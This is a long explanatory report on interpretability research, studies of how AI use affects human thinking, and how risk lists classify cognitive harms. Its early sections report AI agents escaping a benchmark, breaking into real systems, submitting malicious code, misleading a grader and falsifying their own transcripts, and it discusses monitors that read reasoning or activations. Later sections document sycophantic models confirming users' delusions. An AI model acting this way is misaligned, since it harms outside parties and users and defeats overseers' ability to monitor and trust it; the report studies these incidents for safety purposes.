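The first reactions came before Goodfire's technical paper. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports several of them. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside leading models. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

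Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% probably measure different things, though they seem impossible to reconcile. A researcher can know what nearly every neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of them together produce a plan or a lie. Cammarata accepts that his news is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The sparsity result may also be less encouraging than it sounds. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss within Goodfire's limit of 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 35 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many per token. Larger models therefore leave more to explain, even though they need a smaller share of their neurons.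 Even in Goodfire's own test, 320 neurons per layer remained active.

Some neurons are hard to describe briefly. *DUNE* (2026) examines three in a very small Gemma model, one of which responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. It's hard to see that combination as a coarse version of any single concept. However, the study describes the text that activates the neurons, which the "John" example shows can be misleading when nobody checks what a neuron adds.

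Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results carry over to their models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of the methods to transfer but notes that the architectures are secret. Evidence from the largest open models is also limited. Henry points out that Goodfire's one graph of a trillion-parameter model covers what the company calls "a hand-picked slice", and that the company has not begun full audits at that scale.

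### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic had done more than any other company to promote the ambitious programme. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had also shifted over the past year towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

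One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so Anthropic wants monitors that read activations. Another is that AI systems have misbehaved in the real world, including by attacking real people's systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. To explain such cases, investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted or what in its context led it to act.

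This brings Anthropic closer to DeepMind, but the two teams have different reasons. DeepMind's researchers were disappointed by what sparse autoencoders could do, while Lindsey mainly argues that the need has become urgent.

### What investigators could see in 2026

Lindsey writes that the team put significant effort into investigating two sets of incidents during cybersecurity tests. In the first, Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment. Transcripts can only partly support such a conclusion, because a model may notice something without writing it down.

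The second incident was a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that telling the model in replays that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks. Replays can be used to establish which facts affect a model's behaviour without access to its activations, but they can't be used to determine whether the model registered that the person was real and attacked anyway, or whether the information never entered into its decision. Internal methods could in principle distinguish these two explanations, which would call for different remedies.

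Natural language autoencoders have already helped with two problems found during training: Claude Mythos Preview's apparent attempt to mislead a grader and Opus 4.6's unprompted switches of language.

Investigators seem to have explained the year's best-known incident without evidence from inside the models. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity benchmark and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found successful, small-scale falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. According to Henry, neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page one uses the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". METR could not query the main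 model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

The case is a good argument for reading activations, which an agent can't falsify by editing a file. But OpenAI also reported that its existing chain-of-thought monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running, so that cheap tool might have been enough.

### Results that would move each side

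The camps now agree that incomplete tools are worth using. They still disagree about whether more complete explanations would be worth the resources they would require, and about how reassured anyone should be when the tools find nothing in a model.

A pragmatist would have reason to reconsider if neurons or circuits beat simpler methods at a safety task. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides part of this evidence. It found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. Neurons detect harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders lost much the same comparison in 2025. But neurons need no labels, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. In a more telling test, one group of auditors would use neurons and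 another would use prompting and probes to search a large model for a fault that nobody has described in advance.

Cammarata's main argument against superposition would fail if researchers found many circuits in current models that store a concept across unrelated neurons and read it back later. His position would also be weaker if descriptions that work for single neurons stopped working when combined. Transcoders already have this problem, because their small errors grow from layer to layer when they replace all of a model's MLPs. Nobody has yet shown that a model rebuilt from descriptions of its neurons would do better.

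## What studies show about AI use and people's thinking, 2025 to 2026

AI use could affect people's thinking in at least four ways. People may lose practice because a model does work they would otherwise have learned from. They may accept a wrong answer without checking it. A conversation may leave them with false beliefs or with value judgments that aren't their own. They may come to depend on a chatbot and struggle without it. These effects can occur separately. For example, someone who checks every answer still gets less practice at producing one.

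### Two widely cited studies from 2025

In *AI Tools in Society* (2025), Gerlich surveyed 666 people and found that those who often used AI tools tended to score lower on critical thinking. The scores combined self-ratings with performance tests, and Gerlich also interviewed 50 of the participants, according to PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading*. *PAUSE* (Alam, 2026), a paper about a self-assessment tool for AI users, adds that the link was strongest among younger people and that cognitive offloading mediated it, meaning that heavier AI users handed over more mental work and people who handed over more scored lower.

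The same correlations would appear if the cause ran the other way and people who dislike demanding thought handed more of it to AI. A survey that measures everything at about the same time can't distinguish these explanations, and a mediation analysis doesn't help because it assumes a direction. Gerlich's study supports a link between heavy use and weaker critical thinking in this sample. In September 2025, Gerlich published a correction to one of its tables.

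In the other study, Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. They recorded brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical signals at the scalp. As Alam recounts, the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. The researchers called the reduced engagement "cognitive debt".

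The experiment is reasonable evidence that people who let ChatGPT draft an essay do less of the mental work and remember less of the result. But weaker brain connectivity during an easier task doesn't show that they have lost ability. The evidence for a lasting effect comes from a later session in which ChatGPT users wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. Only 18 people completed that session, far too few to estimate the size of any such effect. Turner (2026) nevertheless uses the experiment to support a claim of "cognitive erosion" at work in *AI doesn't need to replace humans to weaken human capability*.

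### Performance after the AI is gone

The best evidence on lost practice comes from three randomised experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, April 2026), which recruited 1,222 people in the US through an online research platform. In the first experiment, everyone got 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, with each problem and its solution already loaded, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the last three problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem and lost no money for skipping or answering wrongly.

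The second experiment repeated the first with some improvements, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admission test. The table gives the results on the final three problems. The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group vs control | Effect size | Skipped, AI group vs control | Effect size |
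|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% vs 74% | −0.45 | 20% vs 11% | 0.27 |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% vs 77% | −0.20 | 10% vs 7% | 0.10 (not significant) |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% vs 89% | −0.42 | 8% vs 1% | 0.42 |

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in their first experiment. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. The check removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the AI group probably kept more weak solvers.

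In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people based on an unaided pretest that everyone took. They also gave the control group a sidebar of pretest solutions the group had already seen, and removed it at the same point. Exclusion rates were now about equal, and the effect on solving shrank by more than half, to about one fewer correct answer in every 17 problems. This is the most trustworthy of the three estimates. The effect on skipping, their measure of persistence, was no longer statistically significant.

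The researchers suspect that the effect varies with how people use the AI. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These people solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and skipped 5%. This comparison isn't randomised, because people chose how to use the AI. Those who said they had not used it solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%. Having access to a chatbot without using it is unlikely to improve anyone's skill with fractions, so stronger or more motivated people probably chose not to use it. The pretest showed no significant difference between the groups, but it had only three easy problems.

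The experiments therefore show that 10 to 15 minutes with an AI that supplies answers can lower unaided performance immediately afterwards, but they don't show why. The control group had just practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems, or five reading problems, that many in the AI group may have barely attempted, so the AI group may have missed an improvement rather than lost an ability. Liu and colleagues also propose that people skipped problems because quick answers make unaided work feel slower than before, and because people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Annoyance at losing a useful tool could also have contributed, since the control group's sidebar had been of little use.

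### Accepting wrong answers

A person can also reason badly while the AI is still available. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish cognitive offloading, in which someone delegates part of a task but keeps reasoning about the whole, like an engineer with a calculator, from what they call cognitive surrender, in which someone adopts the AI's answer as their own without checking it. Shaw and Nave extend the psychological theory that divides thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation by adding AI as a "System 3", which they argue can replace either.

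They tested this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. In the first of three experiments, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random. It gave a short explanation each time.

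People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and it didn't fall significantly among people given more wrong answers.

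The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot caused people's mistakes, because its wrong answers were ones people find tempting even without AI, and people without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The accuracy drop of about 14 percentage points is a better measure of the harm. People also rejected the chatbot's wrong answers more than twice as often as its correct ones, so at least some of them were checking.

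Nor is it clear that they were wrong to trust it. If the chatbot is right with probability p, the results imply an average accuracy of:

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p)

People working alone averaged 45.8% correct. People using a chatbot would beat that average if the chatbot were right more than about 36% of the time, and would average 51% if it were right half the time, as long as they kept using it in the same way. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. The result on confidence is more worrying, because someone who feels surer after a wrong answer has less reason to look for the mistake.

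Across all three experiments, with 1,372 people, neither time pressure nor payment for correct answers with immediate feedback eliminated the pattern. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to do so. Current models would rarely get such easy puzzles wrong, so the finding matters most for questions where models still make mistakes that users can't easily spot.

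### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is harder to notice in personal advice, which seldom has a correct answer to check against. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how common it is in 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the writer behaved badly. When readers had condemned the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

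The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which forum readers had found them at fault, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum readers. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

| Experiment | Felt more "in the right" | Less willing to repair the relationship |
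|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled AI or human | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

The live chat is the strongest test because people had something at stake. It produced the smallest effects, though they are still considerable for a single conversation. Neither a warm, human-like style nor telling people the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to their judgments, so labels and a cooler tone seem unlikely to protect anyone.

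Cheng and colleagues compared flattering advice with critical advice and had no group that received no advice. Some of the gap may therefore come from the critical reply making people doubt themselves, rather than from the flattering one making them surer. The study also measured what people said they would do, not whether they actually apologised. The preprint, also titled *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), suggests the effect may arise because the sycophantic chatbot was significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. People also trusted this chatbot more, rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again.

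### What happens in real conversations

Experiments can show that an AI can distort judgment, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues tried to find out from their 1.5 million Claude conversations, which came from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest for their potential to disempower the user. Failing to correct a minor factual error counts as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion as severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

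| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. In severe cases of reality distortion, Claude told users with elaborate theories of persecution that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". In severe cases of action distortion, it wrote complete messages for users to send to partners or relatives. Users mostly asked for such responses, wanting to know whether they were in the wrong or what to write, and they seldom objected to the answer.

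These figures are rough, and Sharma and colleagues say themselves that their method doesn't give precise estimates. As validation, they report that over 95% of the ratings fell within one severity level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rater who always chose "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Errors matter most for the rarest category. If Opus wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe for reality distortion, about two-thirds of those ratings would be mistakes. The results are better evidence that these patterns exist, and of where they concentrate, than of how common they are.

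Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that seemed to conflict with their values, typically by sending a message Claude had written. Some came back to say "it wasn't me", but most people probably wouldn't come back to say so, so these figures are probably underestimates.

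Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more favourable ratings than average. Ratings were below average where users seemed to have acted against their values, but above average where users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held those beliefs. Training a model directly on such ratings would risk rewarding disempowering answers. Anthropic uses reward models in training. When the researchers tested one on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, it neither encouraged nor discouraged them much.

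Moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unknown, but users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Anthropic reports that sycophancy declined from one generation of its models to the next.

### Dependence

Dependence has the weakest evidence of the four effects, because it takes time to develop and most studies are short. The largest trial that Alam cites is by Fang and colleagues, who followed 981 people through four weeks of chatbot use and more than 300,000 messages. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The trial randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how much to chat, so the link with loneliness may exist because lonely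 people chat more.

About 1 in 1,200 of the Claude conversations showed severe emotional attachment, and about 1 in 2,500 showed severe reliance, which Sharma and colleagues define as being unable to function without the AI. In roughly a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user seemed to have no working support from other people. Here too the direction of cause is uncertain, because a single transcript can't show whether the reliance or the lack of support came first.

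### Evidence of benefit

AI can also improve people's thinking, and the design of the tool seems to matter a lot. Alam describes an experiment by Makransky and colleagues in which a tutoring chatbot prompted students to connect ideas and explain their reasoning. These students did better on an assessment than students who received traditional instruction. In a study by Hong and colleagues, students offloaded routine parts of writing to AI, which freed time for analysis and revision, and their critical thinking improved more than that of the comparison group.

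A school trial by Bastani and colleagues tested ordinary GPT-4 and a version designed as a tutor. Students who practised maths with ordinary GPT-4 solved more problems while they had it, but did worse than the control group once they no longer had it. The tutor version partly avoided this harm, according to Liu and colleagues. The trial's comparison doesn't depend on which students chose to use the tool well, unlike Liu's comparison between people who asked a chatbot for hints and those who asked for answers.

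The gains at work are clearer, but they are gains in output. Turner cites a field experiment with 4,867 software developers in which AI assistance raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. Another, with 6,000 workers, found that some spent 25% less time on email. Neither figure measures whether these people became better or worse at working without AI.

### Whether AI is like earlier tools

People have long relied on notes, calculators, maps and search engines for mental work, and Alam points out that this has usually gone well. If calculators weakened mental arithmetic without making societies worse at mathematics, perhaps the same will be true of AI. The argument is somewhat persuasive, particularly against the view that every lost skill is a harm.

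Liu and colleagues reply that earlier tools took over particular tasks, while AI offers immediate answers to almost anything. They also argue that people need some of the skills a machine can replace in order to learn others. A child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even if a calculator could do the fractions.

AI models also differ from calculators in reliability. Calculator users rarely need arithmetic to catch mistakes, but an AI model can be wrong in ways that only someone with the relevant skill would notice, and its user may have stopped practising that skill. A 2025 observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, which Shaw and Nave cite, found that they performed worse without it after they had become used to its help. If that result holds up, the doctors have lost some of the ability they need to check the AI. The comparison with calculators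 is therefore most convincing for tasks where the AI is dependable or mistakes do little harm.

### A study that could measure long-term effects

Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the AI, so they don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day. The size of a short-term effect doesn't show how long it lasts. A drop of 0.20 standard deviations can't simply add up with each session, because a month of daily use would then produce an absurd drop of six standard deviations. Even years of use might cause no lasting decline if the effect vanished overnight.

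Some studies cover longer periods. Liu and colleagues mention a randomised trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework retained less of the material. Alam summarises a study in which Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions with a teaching program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could solve, and they later did worse on supervised questions. This is among the best long-term evidence of lost practice, though the students and other conditions also changed over those ten years.

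AI researchers have rarely studied how AI use affects people's thinking. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found 10 on cognitive and mental health risks to users, none of them about deskilling. The search did not cover psychology or education journals, where much of this work appears.

A convincing study would assign people at random to different kinds of AI use for months and repeatedly test them without it. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a measure for such "AI-off" tests, which they have tried only in a computer simulation. With Q for a person's unaided score and t for time, it is:

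drift = (Q(t₂) − Q(t₁)) / (t₂ − t₁)

They treat a drift of zero or more as sustainable. That makes sense for experienced workers but not for learners, as these invented scores for three groups of trainees show:

| Group | Score at start | Score after 12 months | Drift per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 74 | +2 |
| AI that gives answers | 50 | 62 | +1 |
| AI that gives hints | 50 | 74 | +2 |

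The trainees who got answers improved, so they pass the test, but they learned only half as much as the others. Only a comparison with the first group shows this. The study would also need a final test some weeks after everyone had stopped using AI, to find out whether those who fell behind catch up. It would also need to test the skill in its intended use, such as whether a doctor notices the AI's mistakes.

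Such a trial would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20, the size in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. If half of the people in the group without AI used it anyway, the expected difference would halve and the required number would rise to almost 1,600 in each group. Comparing an AI that gives answers with one that gives hints would avoid asking anyone to go without AI for a year, but it would measure the effect of the AI's design, not of using AI.

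## How cognitive risks are listed and classified

Companies and regulators have to decide which harms to look for long before anyone finishes a trial like that, and most of them start from a list. Where a harm appears on the list affects who tests for it and what they measure. Existing lists put harms to people's thinking in different places.

### From early taxonomies to the MIT repository

In 2022, Laura Weidinger and colleagues sorted the risks of language models into six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards such as leaked private data, misinformation, malicious uses, human–computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. They placed overreliance and the manipulation of users who trust a human-like system under human–computer interaction, but did not give loss of agency its own area.

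Dozens of other lists followed, and they often used one name for different risks. "Privacy" could mean that a model leaks its training data or that a government spies on people. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) set out to combine the lists in *The AI Risk Repository*. Their search found 17,288 documents. Two reviewers screened these using software that learned from their decisions which documents to show next. They stopped when they were no longer finding relevant ones, leaving 9,343 unread. The team kept 43 documents and has since added 31 that experts recommended. The last batch of these, announced in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), contained nine documents and about 200 risks. By March 2026, the repository held 1,725 risks.

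The researchers copied each risk in its original wording and classified it in two ways. A causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it arises before or after deployment. A domain taxonomy records the kind of harm. To build the domain taxonomy, the team coded as many risks as it could with Weidinger's areas, changed the categories to accommodate the risks that did not fit, and repeated this until every relevant risk fit a category. The final version has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains.

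Cognitive risks are hard to classify in both taxonomies. If a student has a chatbot write every essay and never learns to build an argument, the cause would probably be coded as "other", because the chatbot wrote the essays but the student asked for them. That category contains 21% of the coded risks, including those whose cause was unclear in the original source. The domain could be "overreliance and unsafe use" or "loss of human agency and autonomy", and the coder has to choose one. A single reviewer coded each risk, and nobody has tested whether outsiders would make the same choices.

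Manipulation is even harder to find in the repository, because influence campaigns and fraud are separate subdomains of misuse, while a model's own ability to manipulate people is listed under dangerous capabilities.

The repository can show how much attention a risk has received. The average document covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains. MIT's researchers have also sorted more than 1,000 governance documents by risk, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). But Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe any risk is, so a long list of entries does not show how much harm overreliance causes.

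### Autonomy in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They put human autonomy under systemic risks, next to effects on the labour market, and manipulation under malicious use. The malicious-use category fits a propagandist who uses a model to sway voters better than it fits a model that flatters its user without anyone having planned it. They discuss such flattery, or sycophancy, under autonomy.

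Their account starts from what people need to govern their own lives, first of all competence in making decisions. Besides the loss of critical thinking, they discuss automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system and discount information that contradicts it. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

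The second is self-regulation, which emotional dependence and poor mental health can undermine. OpenAI's data suggest that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. About 0.07%, or some 490,000 people, show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. People who are already vulnerable tend to use AI more, so these figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the attachment or the crises. The evidence on AI companions is mixed, and some studies find that they reduce loneliness.

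The third is good information. A model can explain a medical question to someone who couldn't follow the research, or mislead that person by inventing a detail. Bengio and colleagues count both as effects on autonomy.

This arrangement is more useful than a single entry for "overreliance" because it separates the ways autonomy can fail. But it also puts evidence of very different strength under one heading. Randomised experiments provide evidence of automation bias, whereas much of the research on AI companions only compares heavy users with light ones.

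### Cognition as a category of its own

Two European schemes give harms to thinking a more prominent place. Kommerskollegium's *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade, distinguishes three kinds of risk:

- Informational risks affect the information around people, such as false content that spreads widely.
- Cognitive risks are long-term changes in how people perceive and interpret information.
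- Behavioural risks concern influence over what people choose and do, including nudging, designs that create dependence and "the erosion of autonomous decision-making".

A trade authority is interested in these risks because a company that controls what customers see can shut out competitors without any formal trade barrier. The authority's main argument is that a feature that is lawful and nearly harmless for one person may have a large effect when millions use it for years. EU product-safety law, however, focuses on identifiable harm to individuals.

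The evidence behind this scheme comes largely from research on social media. The analysis cites a 2012 experiment on political participation that involved 61 million people. The experiment shows that an online system can affect offline behaviour, but not that chatbots do.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, wants to protect cognitive integrity, which it describes as "the capacity to think and decide on your own terms". CFG's *Why we turn to AI systems* starts from five needs that lead people to AI: to comprehend, connect, create, communicate and cope. An AI system can help someone meet a need while leaving the thinking to them, or it can meet the need in a way that displaces their thinking, either by doing it for them or by steering them towards its own objectives.

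CFG also criticises the usual focus on mental illness. A diagnosis comes only after months or years of dependence or lost attention, and a company can always point to other causes of a person's depression. CFG would have regulators ask instead whether a particular feature acts on a known pathway to harm. That is easier to test, but unless the pathway is well established, a regulator could ban a feature for a harm it doesn't cause.

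The two schemes differ on how much chatbots tailor their answers to each user. Kommerskollegium assumes that language models give everyone broadly similar answers, so it worries that they make contested claims sound settled. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* emphasises personalisation and cites research in which models agreed more with users they had more information about. CFG's description fits assistants that remember earlier conversations, but Kommerskollegium's concern still applies to people who ask a one-off question.

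| Scheme | Overreliance | Manipulation | Loss of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | Human–computer interaction | Split between misuse and AI safety failures | Human–computer interaction |
| Bengio and colleagues | Systemic risk to autonomy | Malicious use | Systemic risk to autonomy |
| Kommerskollegium | Behavioural risk | Behavioural risk | Behavioural risk |
| CFG | AI replaces a person's thinking | AI steers a person's thinking | Result of either |

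Anyone comparing lists therefore needs to check how each one uses the word "cognitive". None of the three harms in the table is a cognitive risk in the Swedish scheme. The World Economic Forum's *As AI becomes cognitive infrastructure, policy-makers must govern for resilience* (2026) uses the word even more broadly, for AI's role as the main interpreter of information in a whole society.

### How rarely safety research covers these risks

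Listing a risk doesn't guarantee that anyone studies it. Chalkidis and Søgaard found only 10 papers on users' cognitive and mental health at leading AI conferences in 2025, two of which concerned addiction. They counted more than 2,000 on AI safety in general.

They ran a similar search on technical reports and other documents for seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, from 2022 to 2025. Companies considered discrimination from the start and increasingly discussed cyberattacks and weapons, but wrote little about deskilling or addiction.

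Keyword searches miss papers that use other terms. A paper on sycophancy, for example, may be directly relevant to users' judgment without mentioning cognition. The true number is therefore probably higher than ten, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

Chalkidis and Søgaard offer several explanations, which they describe as largely their own perception. Companies work on what the law requires and what makes a product attractive, and academics tend to follow the companies. The most convincing explanation is that some harms are easier to see than others. A reader can recognise hate in a single reply, whereas dependence shows up only across many conversations, and lost skill may not show up in them at all.

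### What an entry needs

A safety team could do little with an entry that says only "overreliance". It would need at least seven pieces of information:

- The mechanism, meaning the steps from a feature of the AI to the harm, so that the team knows what it could change.
- The people affected, because an average over all users can hide a serious effect on a few.
- The severity, with a time period attached.
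- The reversibility, which determines how costly it is to wait for better evidence.
- A grade for the evidence, given separately for each step in the mechanism.
- An indicator that someone can measure before the harm is widespread.
- An owner who has to act when the indicator moves.

None of these schemes supplies all seven for each risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* comes closest, since its experts rated how severe each risk in the MIT taxonomy is, who is vulnerable and who is responsible. They judged users and the public the most vulnerable but at most moderately responsible. For nearly every risk, they assigned high responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study also warns that when many actors share responsibility, none may take it, which is a reason to name one owner for each action.

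### A worked entry: habitual delegation

Medical reviewers commonly grade evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They start randomised trials at "high" and lower the grade if, for example, a trial measured only a substitute for the outcome of interest. With that scale, an entry for the erosion of autonomy through habitual delegation could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A person hands over one kind of decision so often that they can no longer make it well, or no longer notice when the result conflicts with what they want. |
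| Mechanism | A quick, fluent answer makes it easy to skip deliberation. Without practice, the person gets worse at deciding and at checking the AI, which makes the next delegation more likely. |
| People affected | Anyone who delegates regularly. Learners, people in crisis or isolation, and workers who have to catch the AI's mistakes are at greater risk. |
| Severity | Usually small for one decision. High where others depend on the person's judgment, as in medicine, or where a whole profession loses the same skill. |
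| Reversibility | Unknown. Experienced people may recover with practice, but learners have no earlier skill to recover. Some actions, such as ending a relationship, may be permanent. |
| Evidence | Worse unaided performance straight after use: moderate. Lasting loss of skill: low. Choices that no longer fit the person's values: very low. |
| Indicators | Unaided performance compared with a similar group; share of planted AI errors that people catch; how often people's choices contradict priorities they stated beforehand. |
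| Owner | The developer for the product's design, the employer or school for regular tests, and the regulator for researchers' access to data. |

The team based the grades on the studies of unaided performance and the rated Claude conversations. Better evidence would change them. For example, if studies showed that people who had delegated for a year caught up within a few weeks of stopping, the team could lower the severity grade for experienced workers.

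The second indicator resembles what Bengio and colleagues call a reliance drill, a test of whether employees depend too much on AI. Suppose a hospital plants 20 errors among an AI's recommendations in January and another 20 of equal difficulty in July. Staff catch 15 the first time and 9 the second, a fall from 75% to 45%. With so few errors, the fall could be due to chance. If staff caught 30 of 40 and then 18 of 40, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The hospital would then have a reason to act, for example by having staff record their own judgment before they see the AI's.

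A drill measures only skill and vigilance, but the third indicator comes closer to measuring autonomy. Someone might write down that a short commute matters more to them than salary, ask an assistant to compare job offers, and accept the one with the longest commute. They may have learned something that changed their mind, so the team would have to ask why, and count the case only if the person regrets the change or can't explain it.

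### What laws and company frameworks make testable

Manipulation has clearer legal tests than slow loss of skill. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques. The ban covers techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

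Experiments like the Gemini 3 Pro trials can test parts of this, because a comparison group can show whether a technique changed people's decisions. Those trials also showed that regulators need to do more than count manipulative phrases.

Chalkidis and Søgaard read the ban as limited to intended manipulation and conclude that it would not cover addiction. The ban's wording is somewhat broader, because it includes techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. But manipulative or deceptive techniques must still be purposeful, so a chatbot that weakens a skill by being convenient would almost certainly be legal.

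The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies that sign the part on safety agree to assess their most advanced models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse its manipulative abilities to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Evaluators still have to decide what counts as substantial. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks its own framework tracks and left it to other policies.

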